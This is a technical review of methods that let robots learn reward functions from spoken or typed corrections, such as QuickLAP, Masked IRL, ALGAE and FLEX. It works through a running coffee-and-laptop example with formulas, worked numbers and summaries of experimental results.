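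The full model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treat language only as a description of actions. The evaluation used the 91 highest-scoring games, where the players had understood each other best, so the gain could be different with people who communicate less clearly.

The owner of the coffee shouted about the laptop, when they could have shouted about the table or the person the arm was about to hit. By Lin and colleagues' reasoning, the laptop is probably the main concern. Lin and colleagues also note that a customer who asks for JetBlue may still prefer cheap flights, all else being equal. On that view, the owner's silence about the phone beside the laptop leaves it uncertain how much the phone matters. The pragmatic program from the 2020 game would have taken the silence as evidence that the phone matters less. Lin and colleagues' reading is safer in a house,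 where people mention only a small part of what they care about.

### A push and a sentence together

In these three studies, the person contributes only a remark, but someone next to a robot can also push it. A push is as ambiguous as a demonstration because it usually changes several features at once. A sentence can name the right feature but rarely gives an amount. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of input in a single formula and tests it mainly on a simulated car that drives itself until the person takes the wheel and says something like "Stay away from the cones!"

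Each correction goes through four steps:

1. The program compares the path the car had planned with the path after the person's steering, and calculates the change in each feature, ΔΦ.
2. A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) receives the person's words along with these changes. It returns a relevance mask, marking the features the remark is about.
3. A second call to the language model returns two more numbers for each feature. One is a proposed shift μ, the amount by which the weight should change. The other is a confidence between 0 and 1.
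4. The program combines the numbers and updates each weight separately.

The formula in the last step is

change in weight = (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

σ² is the variance the program assigns to the proposed shift, so a small σ² means the program treats the words as reliable. It calculates σ² from the confidence. In the simplest setting, a confidence of 0.76 gives a σ² of about 0.1 and a confidence of 0.24 gives about 10. Λ is the precision of the existing weight, which is one divided by its variance, so a higher Λ makes the weight harder to change. The mask sets Λ low for features the remark is about and high for the others.

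The formula follows from three assumptions. First, the person is noisily rational, so a push that changes a feature by ΔΦ is evidence for a higher weight in proportion to ΔΦ. Second, the new weight is probably close to the old one, with a spread that depends on the mask. Third, the language model's μ is a noisy measurement of the gap between the robot's weight and the person's. If d is the change in one weight, the logarithm of its probability is, apart from a constant,

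dΔΦ − Λd²/2 − (μ − d)²/(2σ²)

This is greatest where its slope is zero, so the update is the d that solves ΔΦ − Λd + (μ − d)/σ² = 0. Without the last term, the solution is d = ΔΦ/Λ, an older rule for learning from pushes alone. With it, the solution is a weighted average of the estimate from the push, ΔΦ/Λ, with weight Λ, and the estimate from the words, μ, with weight 1/σ².

### The update in numbers

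Suppose a driver steers the car 0.5 further from a traffic cone and, as a side effect, 0.8 closer to a puddle. Both features measure safe distance, so ΔΦ is +0.5 for the cone and −0.8 for the puddle.

| Case | ΔΦ | Λ | σ² | μ | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push alone: cone | +0.5 | 1 | – | – | +0.5 |
| Push alone: puddle | −0.8 | 1 | – | – | −0.8 |
| "Stay away from the cone": cone | +0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | +1.86 |
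| The same remark: puddle, not marked as relevant | −0.8 | 100 | 10 | 0 | −0.008 |
| The same remark: puddle, wrongly marked as relevant | −0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | +1.75 |

The car learns from the push alone to avoid cones and, even more strongly, to seek out puddles. The driver never wanted it to seek out puddles; one just happened to be on the side of the road without the cone.

The remark fixes both problems. For the cone, the calculation is (0.1 × 0.5 + 2) / (1 × 0.1 + 1) = 2.05 / 1.1, or 1.86. The words count for about 91% of the average and the push for 9%. For the puddle, the high Λ keeps the weight almost where it was. A Λ of 100 is small compared with the QuickLAP experiments, where the settings make it about a million for any feature outside the mask.

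The last row shows what happens if the language model wrongly interprets the driver's words as also referring to the puddle, with the same high confidence. The puddle's weight rises by 1.75, almost as much as the cone's. The driver has just steered towards the puddle, which is fairly good evidence that puddles are tolerable, but this evidence counts for only 9%. On a narrow road, the car might then stay close to the next cone to avoid a puddle. If the confidence were lower, with a σ² of 10, the steering would outweigh the same mistaken mask and shift, and the puddle's weight would fall by 0.55.

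Overruling the push is sometimes right. In one of the user studies, a participant said "stay away" from an obstacle while accidentally steering towards it, and Abi Nader and colleagues report that the words prevented the wrong update. The arithmetic is the same as in the last row of the table, with a negative ΔΦ, a positive μ and a confident language model. The formula gives the same result whether the driver's hands slipped or the language model misunderstood. It depends on the language model's confidence scores being roughly calibrated, meaning lower when the model is more likely to be wrong. Abi Nader and colleagues list this as an assumption, say the results suggest it is reasonable, and leave a formal test to future work.

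The program also caps each shift μ at five times the size of ΔΦ to prevent instability, though the formula doesn't show this. The cap wouldn't help with the puddle, where it allows a shift of up to 4. If the push leaves a feature unchanged, the cap is zero, so words have no effect on that feature.

If the owner shoves the coffee-carrying robot's arm aside while shouting "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", QuickLAP should sharply increase the weight on distance from the laptop and leave the other weights almost unchanged. If the owner only shouts, every ΔΦ is zero, so the cap reduces every shift to zero and the robot learns nothing. Abi Nader and colleagues designed the method for remarks that accompany a push and leave speech without a push to later research.

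The remark also leaves the phone less protected than it would have been otherwise. Pushing the cup away from the laptop moves it away from the phone too, so a robot that learned from the push alone would have started protecting both. The mask removes this useful side effect as well as the harmful ones.

### Simulated drivers

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested QuickLAP with simulated people, whose true weights they knew. The error in the table is the squared difference between the learned and true weights, averaged over the features, after scaling both weight vectors to the same length. A perfect match has an error of zero. "Push and mask" uses the person's words only to decide which weights may change.

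| Task | Push alone | Push and mask | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm avoiding a block | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 |
| Two-lane road with a cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Two-lane road with a cone and a puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Three lanes, with another car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Four lanes, with several of each | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

The error falls by more than 70%, as the paper's abstract claims, only on the two simplest roads. It falls by 23% on the three-lane road, 35% on the four-lane road, and 56% for the robot arm. Averaged over the four roads, the error falls by about 59%, which is still a large improvement.

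The mask alone, which identifies the features the person meant, achieved surprisingly little except on the two simplest roads. Most of the improvement came from the language model's guess at how far each weight should move. A remark like "Avoid the obstacle" contains no quantity, so this guess must draw on general knowledge, such as that drivers care much more about avoiding a cone than a puddle. Here that knowledge matched the preferences of the simulated driver, who gave distance from the cone a weight of 20 or 40 and distance from the puddle a weight between 1 and 3. The guess might help less for a person with unusual preferences.

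Vague remarks also helped. The simulated drivers used six phrases, from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone." The average error was 0.51 with the push alone, 0.28 when "Be careful" was added, and 0.17 with the most specific phrase.

Language Only, a version of QuickLAP that removes the push from the formula, did about as well as the full method. Its error was 0.043 on the robot arm, compared with 0.044 for QuickLAP, and 0.202 on the four-lane road, compared with 0.206. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the push is unnecessary.

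There are two reasons not to read it that way. First, the simulated remarks were nearly ideal, because all six were about avoiding the cone and most corresponded directly to a feature in the reward. Second, Language Only still had information from the push. The language model's prompt listed how much the person's steering had changed each feature, so "Be careful" came with evidence of a sharp move away from a cone. When the researchers removed this information from the prompt, the model could not identify what vague remarks referred to, and the error rose considerably.

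### Real drivers

Twelve expert users then tried the robot-arm task. After the researchers showed them the path the robot should learn, they moved a simulated arm with a 3D mouse while speaking. QuickLAP and Language Only both came closer to the right weights than push alone, and their errors were similar, as in the simulations.

The results changed when 15 non-experts drove the simulated car with a steering wheel. Each tried all three methods, on a different road each time. QuickLAP had significantly lower error than both push alone and Language Only. Participants also ranked it above both, though only just significantly above Language Only (p = 0.048). They found it easier to understand and more collaborative than push alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

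Abi Nader and colleagues attribute the drop in Language Only to these people's use of indirect phrases such as "move to the right lane", which the simulated drivers never used. A driver who says this is probably worried about a cone on the left but hasn't mentioned it. The reward has a feature for how well the car stays centred in its lane but none for which lane it is in. The full method can give such a remark low confidence and learn from the steering, while Language Only has no other input to learn from.

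The explanation is plausible and fits the formula, but the study doesn't isolate it from other differences between the two groups, since the experts also did a different task with a different device. The sample was also small, at fifteen people. Each person taught a behaviour the researchers had chosen, so the study measures how well people convey a preference they already know. People who are still deciding what they want may well contradict themselves more.

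Speed is another practical problem. Recording the remark took about a second, turning it into text took another one or two, and the two calls to the language model took up to a second and a half each. The total was roughly three to six seconds, by which time the cup would probably be past the laptop. The owner's push affects the arm immediately, but the robot can't use the lesson until the next trip. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that faster models could bring the delay below a second.

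### "Slower", "further", "higher"

Many corrections are comparisons. "Slower" means that a slower version of what the robot just did would be better. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) learn a reward from such remarks without giving the learner a list of named features.

The method trains two neural networks, one that turns a path into a list of numbers and one that turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Each training example is a pair of paths with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. Training adjusts the networks until the second path's numbers minus the first's point in the same direction as the sentence's numbers. This stage doesn't require data about anyone's preferences, since "faster" correctly describes a faster path whether or not people like it.

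When a user watches a path and says "slower", the program adds the numbers for "slower" to the numbers for that path. The sum represents an imaginary path that is like the first but slower. The program then trains a reward function, also a neural network, to give the imaginary path a higher reward than the real one. This training uses the noisily rational model, with the two paths as the only options.

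The program can learn a second thing from each remark. The user said "slower" when they could have said "higher" or "further from the pan", so slowing down was probably the more valuable improvement. The program therefore also trains the reward to rank the slower imaginary path above those that other remarks would have produced. This is the same reasoning as in the JetBlue example, applied to which complaint the user makes first. In simulation, learning from both kinds of information worked better than learning from either alone.

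The usual alternative is to show people two paths and ask which they prefer, which gives the learner at most one bit of information per question. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods with ten people and a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. With remarks, ratings were 23.9% higher on average and each answer took 11.3% less time, including typing. Nine of the ten people found remarks time-efficient, and only one found choosing between paths time-efficient. However, eight found choosing convenient, compared with six for remarks. Oddly, ratings of the robot's best path were lower after the tenth remark than after the fifth. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the small sample or to people being more lenient early on.

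After training, the remark and the change in the path pointed the same way in 85% and 83% of new examples in the two simulated tasks, so about one remark in six pointed the wrong way. Training also pushes the list of numbers for every remark towards the same overall magnitude, so "a touch slower" and "much slower" move the imaginary path by about the same distance, and a user who wants a big change has to ask for it several times.

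Each remark responds to a particular path, so the learner can learn more from the user by choosing carefully which path to show. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, pick the path with the highest expected information gain. This is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say minus the user's own uncertainty about what to say. A good path has a fault that is obvious to the user but that the robot couldn't have predicted. A path with several equally annoying faults is a poor choice, because the user's remark could be about any of them. In a study with ten participants, choosing paths this way raised ratings by 8.31% on average compared with showing paths at random.

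Their simulations also revealed a problem with asking people to choose between paths. As the answers accumulated, the learned reward got better at ranking typical pairs, but the path it scored highest got worse. A robot carries out only its top choice, so this is the error its owner sees.

With Yang and colleagues' model, a laptop's owner would do better to say "further from the laptop" than "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", because the second is not a comparison. Even then, Yang and colleagues warn that the model is limited to objects in its training data, which would have to include laptops. QuickLAP has a similar limitation. Its driving reward has at most six features, all chosen beforehand, and none represents cyclists, so a driver's remark about a cyclist has no corresponding weight to change.

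## Using explanations to decide which features matter

A weight can only scale a feature that the reward already has, so no choice of weights can make up for a missing feature. Relearning the weights can even make the robot's behaviour worse. Suppose that length is the robot's only feature in the earlier example of the two cup paths, where the straight path runs 1 metre past the laptop and the curved one runs 1.5 metres around it. The owner demonstrates the curved path. Its reward exceeds the straight path's by half the weight on length, so the noisily rational model fits the demonstration best when that weight is large and positive. The robot therefore learns that its owner prefers longer paths, and it will take detours even in rooms without a laptop.

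*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* distinguishes three ways in which a set of features can be wrong:

- It can be incomplete, with no feature for something the user cares about.
- It can be cluttered ("over-specified" in the paper), with features the user doesn't care about. These do harm when demonstrations are few. If a bowl stood opposite the laptop every time, "close to the bowl" explains the good paths as well as "far from the laptop" does.
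- It can be pitched at the wrong level of generality, for example with a feature for laptops when the user cares about all electronics.

### Adding what is missing

Before language models, a person had to teach a missing feature by hand. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes one such method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, in which the person guides the robot's arm a few times from above the laptop to somewhere well away from it. A neural network then learns a quantity that falls steadily along each movement, something like "closeness to the laptop". The method works only if the person knows which feature is missing and demonstrates it.

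Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, gave that job to a language model. Their method, ALGAE, works in a loop:

1. The robot plans the best path under its current reward.
2. The language model (GPT-4o) receives this path, a path that the person demonstrated, and a description of the task and the scene. It names one feature that explains what the person did better.
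3. The model writes code to calculate the feature, and the program adds it to the set.
4. Inverse reinforcement learning fits new weights, and the robot plans again. If the new path is close enough to the demonstration, the loop ends.

The "explanations" in ALGAE's title come from the language model. The user only gives demonstrations, so ALGAE can't use a spoken correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" It might still identify the same feature by comparing the user's detour around the laptop with its own straight path.

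Peng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm carrying a coffee mug. The table shows scores for tests in which the relevant object had moved since the demonstrations, from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

| What the person cares about | ALGAE | Model lists all features at once | Model also sets the weights | Raw state, no features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
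| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Keeping the mug upright | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Distance from the person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

ALGAE has a large advantage for the laptop and none for the person, although Peng and colleagues write that it did better on every feature. The two methods that skip the comparison of paths tended to produce many irrelevant features. This problem got worse on a real legged robot in a cluttered room, where the model that wrote the whole reward measured the robot's position relative to every visible object.

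ALGAE's last step checks whether the new path is close enough. In the experiments, this check compared the two paths on the true features, which a robot in a house doesn't have. ALGAE also never removes a feature it has added, so a wrong guess stays in the reward.

### A mask that demonstrations can overrule

In Masked IRL, Hwang and colleagues give a neural network all 19 numbers of the state and use the person's words to discourage it from relying on most of them. A language model reads the instruction and returns a relevance mask over these numbers. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has ones for the three coordinates of the robot's hand and the three of the laptop, and zeros for the other 13.

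The simplest use of a mask is deletion, which replaces every number marked zero before the network receives it. Hwang and colleagues leave the numbers in place and penalise the network for responding to them. During training, the program adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and measures how far the reward moves:

L_mask = Σ (1 − m_j) × |r(state with number j disturbed) − r(state)|

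The sum runs over the numbers j and over the states in a demonstration, and the program averages it over the demonstrations. For a relevant number, m_j is 1 and the term disappears. The network then minimises

L_IRL + λ × L_mask

where L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations and λ sets the balance.

If the language model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, demonstrations can correct the mistake under the masking penalty but not under deletion. In the two-path example, with a weight of −1 on length, let w be the amount the robot's reward falls for each step near the laptop, and suppose the masking penalty is 5 per unit of w. Near w = 0, each curved demonstration improves the fit by about 2.5 per unit of w, so after two demonstrations the best choice is still w = 0. After three it is about 0.21, which is enough to send the cup round the laptop, and after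 ten it is about 0.61. Under deletion, w stays at zero however many demonstrations the owner gives, because the network never receives the laptop's position.

In the experiments, deletion worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Masked IRL worked well with both. A network that received the instruction but no mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it, and was up to 15% worse at picking the better of two paths. On a real robot arm, Hwang and colleagues also measured regret, the reward a robot loses by taking the path it rates highest instead of the truly best one. With the language model's masks, Masked IRL had 44.8% less regret than the unmasked network. With perfect masks it had 59.4% less, so mask errors still increased its regret.

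When an instruction is vague, another language model first infers what the person probably meant by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the owner says "Stay away" and the demonstrated path rises from the table while the shortest path does not, the most likely completion is "Stay away from the table". If several completions fit, the model should return all of them.

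Hwang and colleagues tested this on remarks that left out the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The model's answers included the right completion 76.4% of the time. It averaged only 1.12 answers per remark, so it probably gave just one answer in most of the cases it got wrong. With the completed instructions, 71% of the numbers marked relevant were relevant, up from 53%. The figure was 79% for instructions that were clear from the start. The share of relevant numbers that the mask marked fell slightly, from 91% to 88%, although the paper describes every measure as improved. Each preference in this test involved only one feature, which makes the missing word easier to guess.

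Given "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the language model should mark the positions of the hand and the laptop as relevant, and perhaps the hand's rotation, since tilting a cup can spill the coffee. It can't mark the phone, because none of the 19 numbers describes it. Masked IRL addresses clutter but not the other two faults.

### Reasons attached to a choice

People can also give reasons when they compare two paths. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind Masked IRL) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box big enough for toys. In every training comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A learner that records only which box the person prefers can explain every answer by colour, and will then choose a small red box over a large blue one.

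Their method, ReCouPLe, collects a reason with each answer, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers ψ, and a neural network turns each path into a list of the same length, φ. The program splits φ into the part that points along ψ and the part at right angles to it:

φ_reason = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ, and φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Training pushes the network to account for the person's choice through the first part of the reward. In a strict version, the rest of the reward must be equal for the two paths. A looser version only encourages the reason to account for more of the difference in reward than everything else does, which suits choices that people make for several reasons. Both versions are penalties, as in Masked IRL, so the rest of the path's description remains available for other purposes. When the researchers swapped the colours,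 the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives.

In the coffee example, the owner would see two paths, choose one and add "because it doesn't risk spilling on my laptop". With that explanation, the robot would not attribute the choice to the curve of the path or the colour of the table.

### The same reward for new objects

A reward with exactly the right features for one table may still fail on another. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, address this without changing the reward. First, a language model compares the person's demonstrations with shortest paths and writes down a likely purpose, such as keeping liquids away from water-sensitive electronics. When the robot meets a new scene, the model then matches each new object either to an object from training or to a category called "distractor". The robot scores a path past a phone as if the phone were the laptop:

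R_new(path) = R(f(path))

where f stands for the replacement of objects. The weights stay as they were.

The purpose matters because objects can be alike in many ways. After a robot has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class, matching by appearance or wording favours a toothbrush over modelling clay. In simulation, with more than 50 new objects, GIFT picked the better of two paths more often than methods that matched objects by picture, by description, or with a language model that wasn't given the purpose. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% on two simpler tasks, one of which was carrying a mug, and by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer.

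The match is all or nothing, so an old calculator would get the same full protection as the laptop. Amin and colleagues also warn that the language model may vary unpredictably in how broadly it describes a purpose. Their prompt encourages broad descriptions by telling the model to name categories instead of objects. An owner who cared only about the laptop couldn't tell GIFT so, because it learns from demonstrations and doesn't accept comments.

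### Add, generalise, mask

FLEX tries to repair all three faults by editing the features in response to what the user says. After the user watches the robot's path and gives a correction, GPT-4o carries out three operations in order.

In the first operation, ADD, the model checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names one new feature and writes code to calculate it. Next, in GENERALIZE, the model writes down the purpose of the correction in at most two sentences, checks each feature against that purpose, and may widen a feature from one object to a property that several objects share. In the last operation, MASK, the model labels the features one at a time, using 1 if the robot needs the feature to calculate its reward and 0 if it doesn't. FLEX then deletes every feature labeled 0 and fits the weights to demonstrations as ALGAE does.

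Suppose the robot's features include its distance from a wooden bowl but nothing about the laptop, and the owner shouts, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

| Operation | What the model works out | Features afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | Nothing in the set covers the laptop | Bowl, laptop |
| GENERALIZE | The purpose is to prevent damage to a device | Bowl, electronics |
| MASK | The bowl has no bearing on that purpose | Electronics |

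The phone is now protected, although the owner never mentioned it. The word "electronic" came from the scene description, where researchers had listed each object's properties. The laptop and the phone are also both "metal", but that property would have covered any spoon on the table too. The prompt tells the model to pick the property that reflects the purpose.

The order matters because each operation works on the result of the one before. If GENERALIZE ran before ADD, there would be no laptop feature to widen, and the phone would stay unprotected until another round. MASK runs last so that it evaluates features in their final form, including any newly added ones. The FLEX paper notes that other orders require repeating the cycle to reach a consistent set.

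FLEX has no operation that narrows a feature. If "electronics" is too broad, the user has to hope that MASK removes it and that ADD then adds back only the laptop.

Widening a feature to cover more objects can also weaken its effect, because the sample code in FLEX's prompt averages over all matching objects. Suppose each step near the laptop weighs −0.2, and the straight path spends four steps there. With only the laptop on the table, the straight path scores −1.8, including −0.8 for those steps, and the robot takes the curved path, which scores −1.5. If a phone also lies at the far end of the table, the average falls to two steps per object, the straight path scores −1.4, and the robot carries the coffee past the laptop. New demonstrations could correct the weight, but the person giving them would first have to notice the problem.

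### Seven scenarios and five corrections

The first experiment tested whether a robot needs all three operations. A simulated robot crossed a 9-by-9 grid in seven scenarios, each with a different combination of faults. In the kitchen version, the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove". The robot should have avoided all hot appliances, and a fridge was irrelevant. Scores run from 0 to 1, as before. "Mask only" starts with a long list of features and deletes from it, while "free rewrite" has the language model write a complete new list in one go.

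| Edits needed | ALGAE | Mask only | Free rewrite | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's own operations, so methods with one operation predictably fail at jobs that need another. The comparison with the free rewrite is more informative. The same language model scored only 0.64 on the easiest job when it could make any edit, so dividing the work into small questions evidently helps.

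When the operations were tested separately on 105 trials, ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6%, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one of them. FLEX's high scores suggest that many are harmless or that a later operation corrects them, as when MASK removes a feature that ADD wrongly added.

The second experiment gave a simulated arm five corrections in a row, with different objects on the table each time. In the coffee version:

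1. The user sees only a bowl, mistakenly thinks it matters, and says, "Go near the bowl."
2. A laptop appears, and the user says, "Don't spill on my laptop."
3. The bowl and the laptop overlap, so the robot's path is pulled both ways. The user says, "Wait, ignore the bowl now."
4. A phone overlaps with the laptop. The path looks fine, and the user has no complaint.
5. The laptop is gone and the phone remains. The user says, "Don't spill on my phone too."

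The researchers expected FLEX to widen "laptop" to "electronics" at the fifth correction. But on average across this task and two similar ones with a lit candle and a bowling ball, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and did well on all the later tables. It presumably widened the feature as soon as the user mentioned the laptop. The other methods got worse with more corrections because they accumulated irrelevant features.

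Twelve people from a university, five of whom had little or no experience with robots, then typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both ALGAE and the mask-only method for understanding what they wanted. FLEX also beat ALGAE on how well the robot did the task and on avoiding unintended changes, but differences in ease of use were not significant.

The researchers chose a fixed preference for each task, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed participants the ideal path next to the robot's current one. The study therefore tests how well FLEX interprets people's descriptions of a visible difference between two paths. A person at home has only a vague idea of the better path, and may not have decided whether a phone counts as electronics. The participants watched a simulation because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. The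 researchers later checked the corrections on a real arm, using demonstrations from experts.

### Do words tell a robot how much?

FLEX uses language only to identify features and learns their weights from demonstrations. It models the probability of a correction as depending only on the user's true features and the robot's current ones, so two users with the same features but very different weights would be expected to say the same things.

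In the FLEX paper's counterexample, the user says "Stay even further away from the laptop" to a robot that already avoids the laptop, but not by enough. ADD finds no missing feature and there is no reason for MASK to delete the laptop, so FLEX changes nothing that would increase the distance, even if the user repeats the correction on every trip.

The original shout, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", can also be a complaint about a feature's weight, if the robot already has a laptop feature and still swings too close. The wording doesn't show whether the feature is missing or has the wrong weight, so a listener has to compare the words with what the robot already takes into account.

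Raising the weight may not help either. The example distance feature in FLEX's prompt counts only the part of a path that comes within 0.4 units of the object. Once the whole path is outside that margin, the feature is zero and no weight will push the cup further away. Responding to "even further" would then require changing the code that defines the feature, so features and weights are less separate than the mathematics suggests.

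Sumers and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and QuickLAP also used language to learn how much each feature matters. The most direct evidence against FLEX's assumption comes from QuickLAP, where most of the improvement came from the language model's guesses about the weights.

QuickLAP, however, started with the right features, whereas the FLEX experiments started with the wrong ones. Adjusting the weights does not help in that case. Similarly, when ALGAE's language model listed all the features at once, letting it also set the weights made little difference on most tasks, but finding the right laptop feature raised the score from about 0.6 to 0.93. A robot probably needs to identify the relevant features first, and can then learn about their weights from the same sentence.

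How much a robot can learn from an explanation depends on whether it shares a scale with the speaker. For robots that handle objects by touch, *TacStyle* (2026) suggests that users may need to label only a few examples to build such a scale, such as the gentlest and the most forceful style, after which a language model can place other requests in between. An owner could similarly label two paths past the laptop, one much too close and one much farther away than necessary.

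FLEX learns its weights from demonstrations, which can fail to show that a person cares about a feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and passes the laptop at varying distances. The paper gives each feature a value β for how carefully the person demonstrates it, and a path's probability depends on β multiplied by the feature's weight, θ. If β is near zero, the demonstrations look the same whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was busy with the cup. FLEX could therefore add a laptop feature after the owner's shout, fit it to careless demonstrations and give it a weight close to zero.

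A shout of "don't spill" should be enough to rule out that the person doesn't care about the laptop or wants the coffee closer to it. FLEX discards the weight's sign along with its size, though the sign is the part that words convey well.

### When common sense is wrong

All these methods use a language model as a source of ordinary human priorities. Peng and colleagues say that ALGAE works only when those priorities match what the user wants, and the FLEX paper says that its method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The FLEX experiments don't measure how badly it breaks down, because they test only preferences that most people share: keeping coffee away from electronics, flames away from paper, and heavy balls away from glass.

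Suppose an owner says the cup should travel above the wooden bowl, which catches drips, and later shouts, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" In the FLEX paper's illustration, that sentence leads MASK to delete the bowl feature, though the speaker never mentions the bowl. With this owner, the model might keep the feature, because the prompt includes earlier corrections. If it doesn't, FLEX has treated the bowl as irrelevant because the second correction didn't mention it, whereas Lin and colleagues would have left its relevance uncertain. This mistake is also harder to fix than in Masked IRL. FLEX deletes the feature, so further demonstrations over the bowl can't restore it, and the owner has to mention the bowl again.

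Odd preferences cause less trouble when people state them outright. Hwang and colleagues created 242 simulated preferences by making each of five features attractive, unattractive or irrelevant, so some simulated people wanted the mug close to the laptop. The language model could still write a correct mask, because "stay close to the laptop" and "stay away from the laptop" depend on the same numbers.

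The model can go wrong more easily when it guesses at a reason. An owner may be protecting the laptop because it is borrowed, and not care about a battered phone beside it. The model should then generalise to "borrowed things" rather than "electronics", but GENERALIZE can use only the properties in the scene description, and an engineer is unlikely to have listed who owns each object.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* describes a correction in which the user moves an object and leaves the robot's motion unchanged. Only the object that moved can explain the correction, so it doesn't depend on such guesses. For example, an owner could slide the borrowed laptop out from under the cup's path and leave the phone where it was.

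## Reward functions written as code by language models

FLEX and ALGAE have a language model write code for one feature at a time, then fit the weights to demonstrations. A language model can also write the whole reward function, including the weights and how the terms combine. The user then only has to describe the task and say what went wrong. Without demonstrations, however, there is no data to correct a bad weight, so someone has to check in another way that the program rewards what the user meant.

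Most systems of this kind work in a loop:

1. An engineer gives the language model a description of the robot's world, including the names of the measurements it can use.
2. The user types a request.
3. The model writes a reward function as a program.
4. A planner or a training algorithm looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. A planner works out the next moves while the robot is acting. Reinforcement learning has the robot practise, usually in simulation, and produces a controller that picks an action in each state.
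5. A person or another program judges the behaviour.
6. The model revises the reward function in response, and the loop repeats.

Suppose the owner asks for coffee and then adds, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A model might write this:

```python
def reward(s):
    to_owner = distance(s.cup, s.owner)
    r = -to_owner
    r -= 10 * max(0, 0.3 - distance(s.cup, s.laptop))
    r -= 2 * s.tilt
    r += 5 * (to_owner < 0.1)
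    return r
```

The program runs at every time step, and the robot tries to maximise the total reward. The first two lines of the body measure the cup's remaining distance in metres and subtract it. The next line applies a penalty when the cup is within 30 centimetres of the laptop, measured across the table top, rising to 3 per step directly above it. The tilt line penalises tipping the cup, which the owner never mentioned but which causes spills. The last term adds a bonus of 5 whenever the cup is within 10 centimetres of the owner.

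Researchers call this a dense reward because it indicates at every step whether the robot is getting closer. With a sparse reward, such as the bonus alone, the robot gets no information until it reaches the owner by chance.

Now suppose the cup stays upright and moves about 10 centimetres per step. The straight path takes 10 steps and passes over the laptop halfway. A half-circle around the laptop takes 15 steps.

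| | Straight | Half-circle |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining distance, added up | −4.5 | −9.0 |
| Penalty near the laptop | −9.0 | 0 |
| Total if the trip ends on delivery (one bonus) | −8.5 | −4.0 |
| Total if the simulation always runs for 20 steps | +41.5 | +21.0 |

The robot's route depends on the rule for when a trip ends, which isn't in the reward function. If the trip ends on delivery, the robot goes around the laptop. If the simulation always runs for 20 steps, the robot collects the bonus again at every step after it arrives. Arriving five steps earlier is then worth an extra 25, so the robot carries the coffee straight over the keyboard, even though the line about the laptop is the same.

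### Three systems from 2023

The most cautious approach is to have the language model fill in numbers and nothing else. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, wrote a fixed set of reward terms in advance and combined them as

R = −Σ wᵢ × n(rᵢ)

Each r is the difference between a measurement and a target ψ. For the height h of a robot's body, for example, r = h − ψ. The function n turns this difference into a positive size, and w is the weight. The language model, GPT-4, chooses the weights and targets in two stages. It first completes a template that describes the motion in ordinary words, then turns that description into numbers. When the researchers removed the first stage, the model often rewarded an open drawer but left out the reward for moving the robot's hand to the handle.

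A planner recalculates the robot's moves at every control step, so the user sees the effect of a new reward right away and can comment again. In one test task, the user asks the robot to lift a paw and then says "Lift it even higher", which the model can handle by raising ψ. FLEX could not respond to "even further" in an equivalent way. In another demonstration, four instructions were enough to get a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk.

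Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 simulated tasks, nine with the four-legged robot and eight with an arm and a dexterous hand. It solved 90% of them. They mainly compared it with Code as Policies, in which a language model writes a program out of ready-made movements such as "open the hand". Code as Policies solved 50%. It did well when a ready-made movement suited the task, so the size of the gap depends partly on the short list of movements the researchers gave it.

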